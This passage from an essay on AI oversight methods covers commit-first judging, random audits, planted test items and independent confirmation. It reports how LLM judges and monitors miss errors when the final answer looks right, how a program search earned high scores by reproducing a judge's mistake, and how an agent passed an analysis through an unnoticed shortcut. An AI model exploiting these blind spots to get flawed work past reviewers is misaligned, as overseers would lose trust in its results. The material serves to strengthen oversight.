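Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene, which may be smudged, with a clear print from a known person. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* warns that examiners tend to work backwards from the clear print and may find features in the mark that aren't there. Linear sequential unmasking reduces this risk. In this procedure, described in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the examiner records the features of the mark before seeing the clear print and must document any later changes. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI put more emphasis on this order of work after a mistaken identification, partly because an inquiry had criticised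 its examiners' circular reasoning.

For AI work, the procedure could be:

1. The overseer reads the solution without the reference answer and records a verdict, naming the first wrong step if there is one.
2. The overseer then sees the reference answer.
3. The overseer can change the verdict only by explaining what was wrong with the first one, which stays on record.

The third step is important because, in the answer-swap experiment, monitors with a reference answer passed many solutions whose false steps they had identified without one. A record of the earlier verdict would show that someone had found an error and that only the certificate had changed.

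In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem before seeing the solution and accepts only a matching answer. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this on small programming tasks. In each run, one model wrote 96 programs in twelve rounds, and the best two from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel ran a second, hidden set of tests to find out which programs worked.

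One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. Many programs also merged 1 to 2 with 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge cited the line that did this as a reason for a perfect score. The table shows how many programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

| | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge that solves the task first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
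| Reading durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

Committing to a solution first kept the judge from relying on the candidate's answer, but it made the scores depend on the judge's solution being right. On the second task that solution was wrong, so the search could earn high scores by reproducing the judge's mistake.

Gozel recommends first measuring how often the judge can solve such tasks itself. This cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither solved the duration task in three attempts. Haiku solved the range task every time, but Opus solved it only once. Opus's perfect result in the table may therefore be partly luck, since a wrong first answer could have misled it there too.

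The judge should also be able to look at the work again before its final decision. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), judges first extracted evidence from the answers and then had to decide from that record alone. With this restriction, they agreed with human preferences less often, were less consistent when the answers were reordered, and used more computation.

An overseer who commits to a verdict first can also become attached to it. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) mentions frequent complaints that referees don't change their scores enough after authors reply.

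A reviewer handing work to another may do better to suggest a check than to pass on a verdict. Brown and colleagues found that a note saying the work contained a certain kind of error influenced a judge far more than a note asking the judge to check for it. So "check where the youth price came from" is a safer message than "an expert found that the youth price is wrong".

### Random audits

All these procedures require someone to examine the work. An overseer usually doesn't examine work further once it passes a conclusion check, so its errors stay hidden unless the overseer selects some of this work at random and checks its reasoning in full.

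Take the overseer described earlier, who passed 1,695 results from a fairly accurate assistant, of which 80 (4.7%) were wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen result is correct is 1 − 0.0472 = 0.9528. The chance that all of n results are correct is approximately 0.9528 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of including at least one wrong result is:

1 − 0.9528ⁿ

For n = 62, this is 95%. But the auditor also has to recognise the error, and reviewers for the BMJ found only about 30% of the major errors that researchers had planted. The table shows how many audits are needed for a 95% chance of recognising at least one wrong result.

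| Share of wrong results the auditor recognises | 4.7% of passed work is wrong | 1% of passed work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 | 299 |
| Half | 126 | 598 |
| 30% | 211 | 998 |

Sixty-two audits can reveal a problem but are too few to measure it well. If a perfect auditor finds three errors among them, the best estimate is that 4.8% of the passed work is wrong, but the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13.5%. If the auditor finds none, the rate could still be as high as 4.7%.

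Audits also reveal faults that comparing the result with a correct answer would miss. In the fly laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare the insects' average speed with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly was typical, so the result was close enough to the right answer to pass, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps. On another set of flies, the same method could give a badly wrong answer.

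The main burden of these checks is reading time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading the log takes half an hour, so 62 such audits would take 31 hours. The auditor can't safely save time by asking the agent to summarise its reasoning, because such summaries can be incomplete or wrong.

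Automated auditors are cheaper, but the conclusion can influence them too. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested models that score solutions step by step. They caught 69.5% to 93.8% of flawed arguments when the final answer was wrong, but only 41.6% to 67.8% when it was right. They were worst at detecting missing steps.

In this example, 62 checks of flagged work would find about four errors on average, compared with three for 62 checks of passed work. The overseer's suspicions add very little, so random audits are less wasteful than they seem, even though most of the results they examine are correct. They also show how many errors the overseer misses.

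### Test items

Another way to measure an overseer's judgement is to mix work already known to be right or wrong into what they review, without letting them know which items are tests. The share of wrong test items they flag is an estimate of d, and the share of correct ones they flag is an estimate of h.

Suppose the overseer flags 10 of 50 wrong items and 30 of 200 correct ones. Then d is 0.20, h is 0.15 and their ratio is 1.33. With so few items, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.5, so it takes many test items to tell whether the overseer's flags are useful.

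The correct items should include surprising results, such as the birthday problem, or the test will make the overseer look better than they are. The proportion of surprising results also affects the measured rate. Suppose the overseer flags 60% of surprising correct results and 2% of ordinary ones. If one in ten of the AI's correct results is surprising, h is 7.8%. If half the correct test items are surprising, the unweighted figure is 31%. The organiser should count the two kinds separately and combine them in the proportions found in real work.

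The wrong items are harder to make realistic, because planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. A person can plant only errors they can think of, while AI systems may make mistakes that no person would. A planted error may also be inconsistent with the work around it. If someone changes one ticket price but leaves the total alone, a reviewer can notice that the sum doesn't add up. When an agent guesses the price, it uses that guess to calculate the total, so the sum is consistent. A real error may also have passed the system's own checks, which a planted one never went through.

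Physicists have a similar problem when they hide a result by adding false events to their data. Klein and Roodman stress that the false events must resemble real ones as closely as possible, and suggest using real detector events when simulations are not realistic enough. An organisation can likewise build its test items from errors its AI system has made. The OpenAI papers with the wrong sign would be good examples for a reviewer who had not heard about them. But an organisation can use only the errors that somebody has found, so the estimate of d will probably still be too high.

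Test items take up reviewers' time and produce no usable work. The organiser also has to keep track of them and remove them afterwards, so that a deliberately wrong figure doesn't end up in a real report.

### Independent confirmation

The strongest check is to get the same result with a method that would not repeat the same error. The muon teams' analysis included such a check. When two particles hit a detector at almost the same moment, they can look like a single particle with more energy. Three of the four ways of processing the data identified individual particles and had to correct for this. The fourth added up all the energy and needed no correction, so it could have given a different answer if the correction had been badly wrong.

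Whoever repeats the work should ideally not know the first result. The four measurements of the speed of light suggest that using different methods is not enough if everyone knows which answer to expect.

Researchers can check a prediction against new data, as Poplin's team did with eye photographs. Mathematicians can have Lean check a proof, but someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem.

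Replication in the social sciences shows how much ordinary review can miss. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports on attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from already published papers. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on how the researchers defined success, with a median of 49.3%. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong, and the project chose only positive findings, so some weakening was to be expected.

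Replication is expensive, so it would be useful to predict which findings will fail to replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that none of three automated methods could do this consistently.

### Work that allows none of these checks

Suppose an AI system argues that a more capable successor will remain safe when it runs a company's computers. The reviewers already know what the argument is meant to show, so hiding the conclusion is pointless. They cannot work out the answer themselves first. If they cannot follow the argument, an audit will not find its errors. They have no earlier systems of that ability to use as test items, and the only way to test the claim fully is to let the successor run the computers.

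Advice on whether a treaty will prevent a war in thirty years has much the same problem. Nobody can test the advice in time, and experts may disagree about which past cases are relevant.

Questions of taste may have no correct answer to check. Of the 27 standard set-ups for automated judges that Gozel examined, three involved subjective tasks for which committing to an answer in advance had no clear meaning.

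Overseers can often check parts of such work, for instance by confirming that the quotations in a treaty analysis are real or by testing the successor on smaller tasks. These checks can reveal errors, but they leave the main judgement unconfirmed. An overseer who accepts that judgement because it sounds reasonable is again evaluating the work by its conclusion, and should limit how much depends on that judgement.

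### When to keep the conclusion check

Checking everything closely would avoid selective scrutiny, but it is usually a poor use of time. Suppose an assistant produces 2,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and each full check takes half an hour. Checking them all takes 1,000 hours. A reviewer who recognises 30% of the errors finds 30, spending over 33 hours per error found. If the reviewer also mistakenly objects to 5% of the correct results, that holds up 95 of them.

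Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much an error would cost. If a check costs £30, the reviewer recognises every error and 4.7% of the work is wrong, checking saves money only when the average error would do more than about £640 of damage. Checking therefore makes sense for a bridge design but not for a restaurant recommendation. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

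A conclusion check can direct this effort well when d/h is high. The first overseer described earlier, whose ratio was 12, flags 160 of 1,000 results, of which 120 are wrong. If they recognise every error, checking the flagged results takes 80 hours, or 40 minutes per error found. Checking all 1,000 results would take 500 hours and find 200 errors, or two and a half hours per error.

This holds only while the ratio stays high, so the overseer has to measure it with test items and audits, and again when the AI system changes or the work moves into an unfamiliar field. Eighty wrong results raise no suspicion even at a ratio of 12, so the overseer should never take the lack of an alarm as proof that a result is sound.
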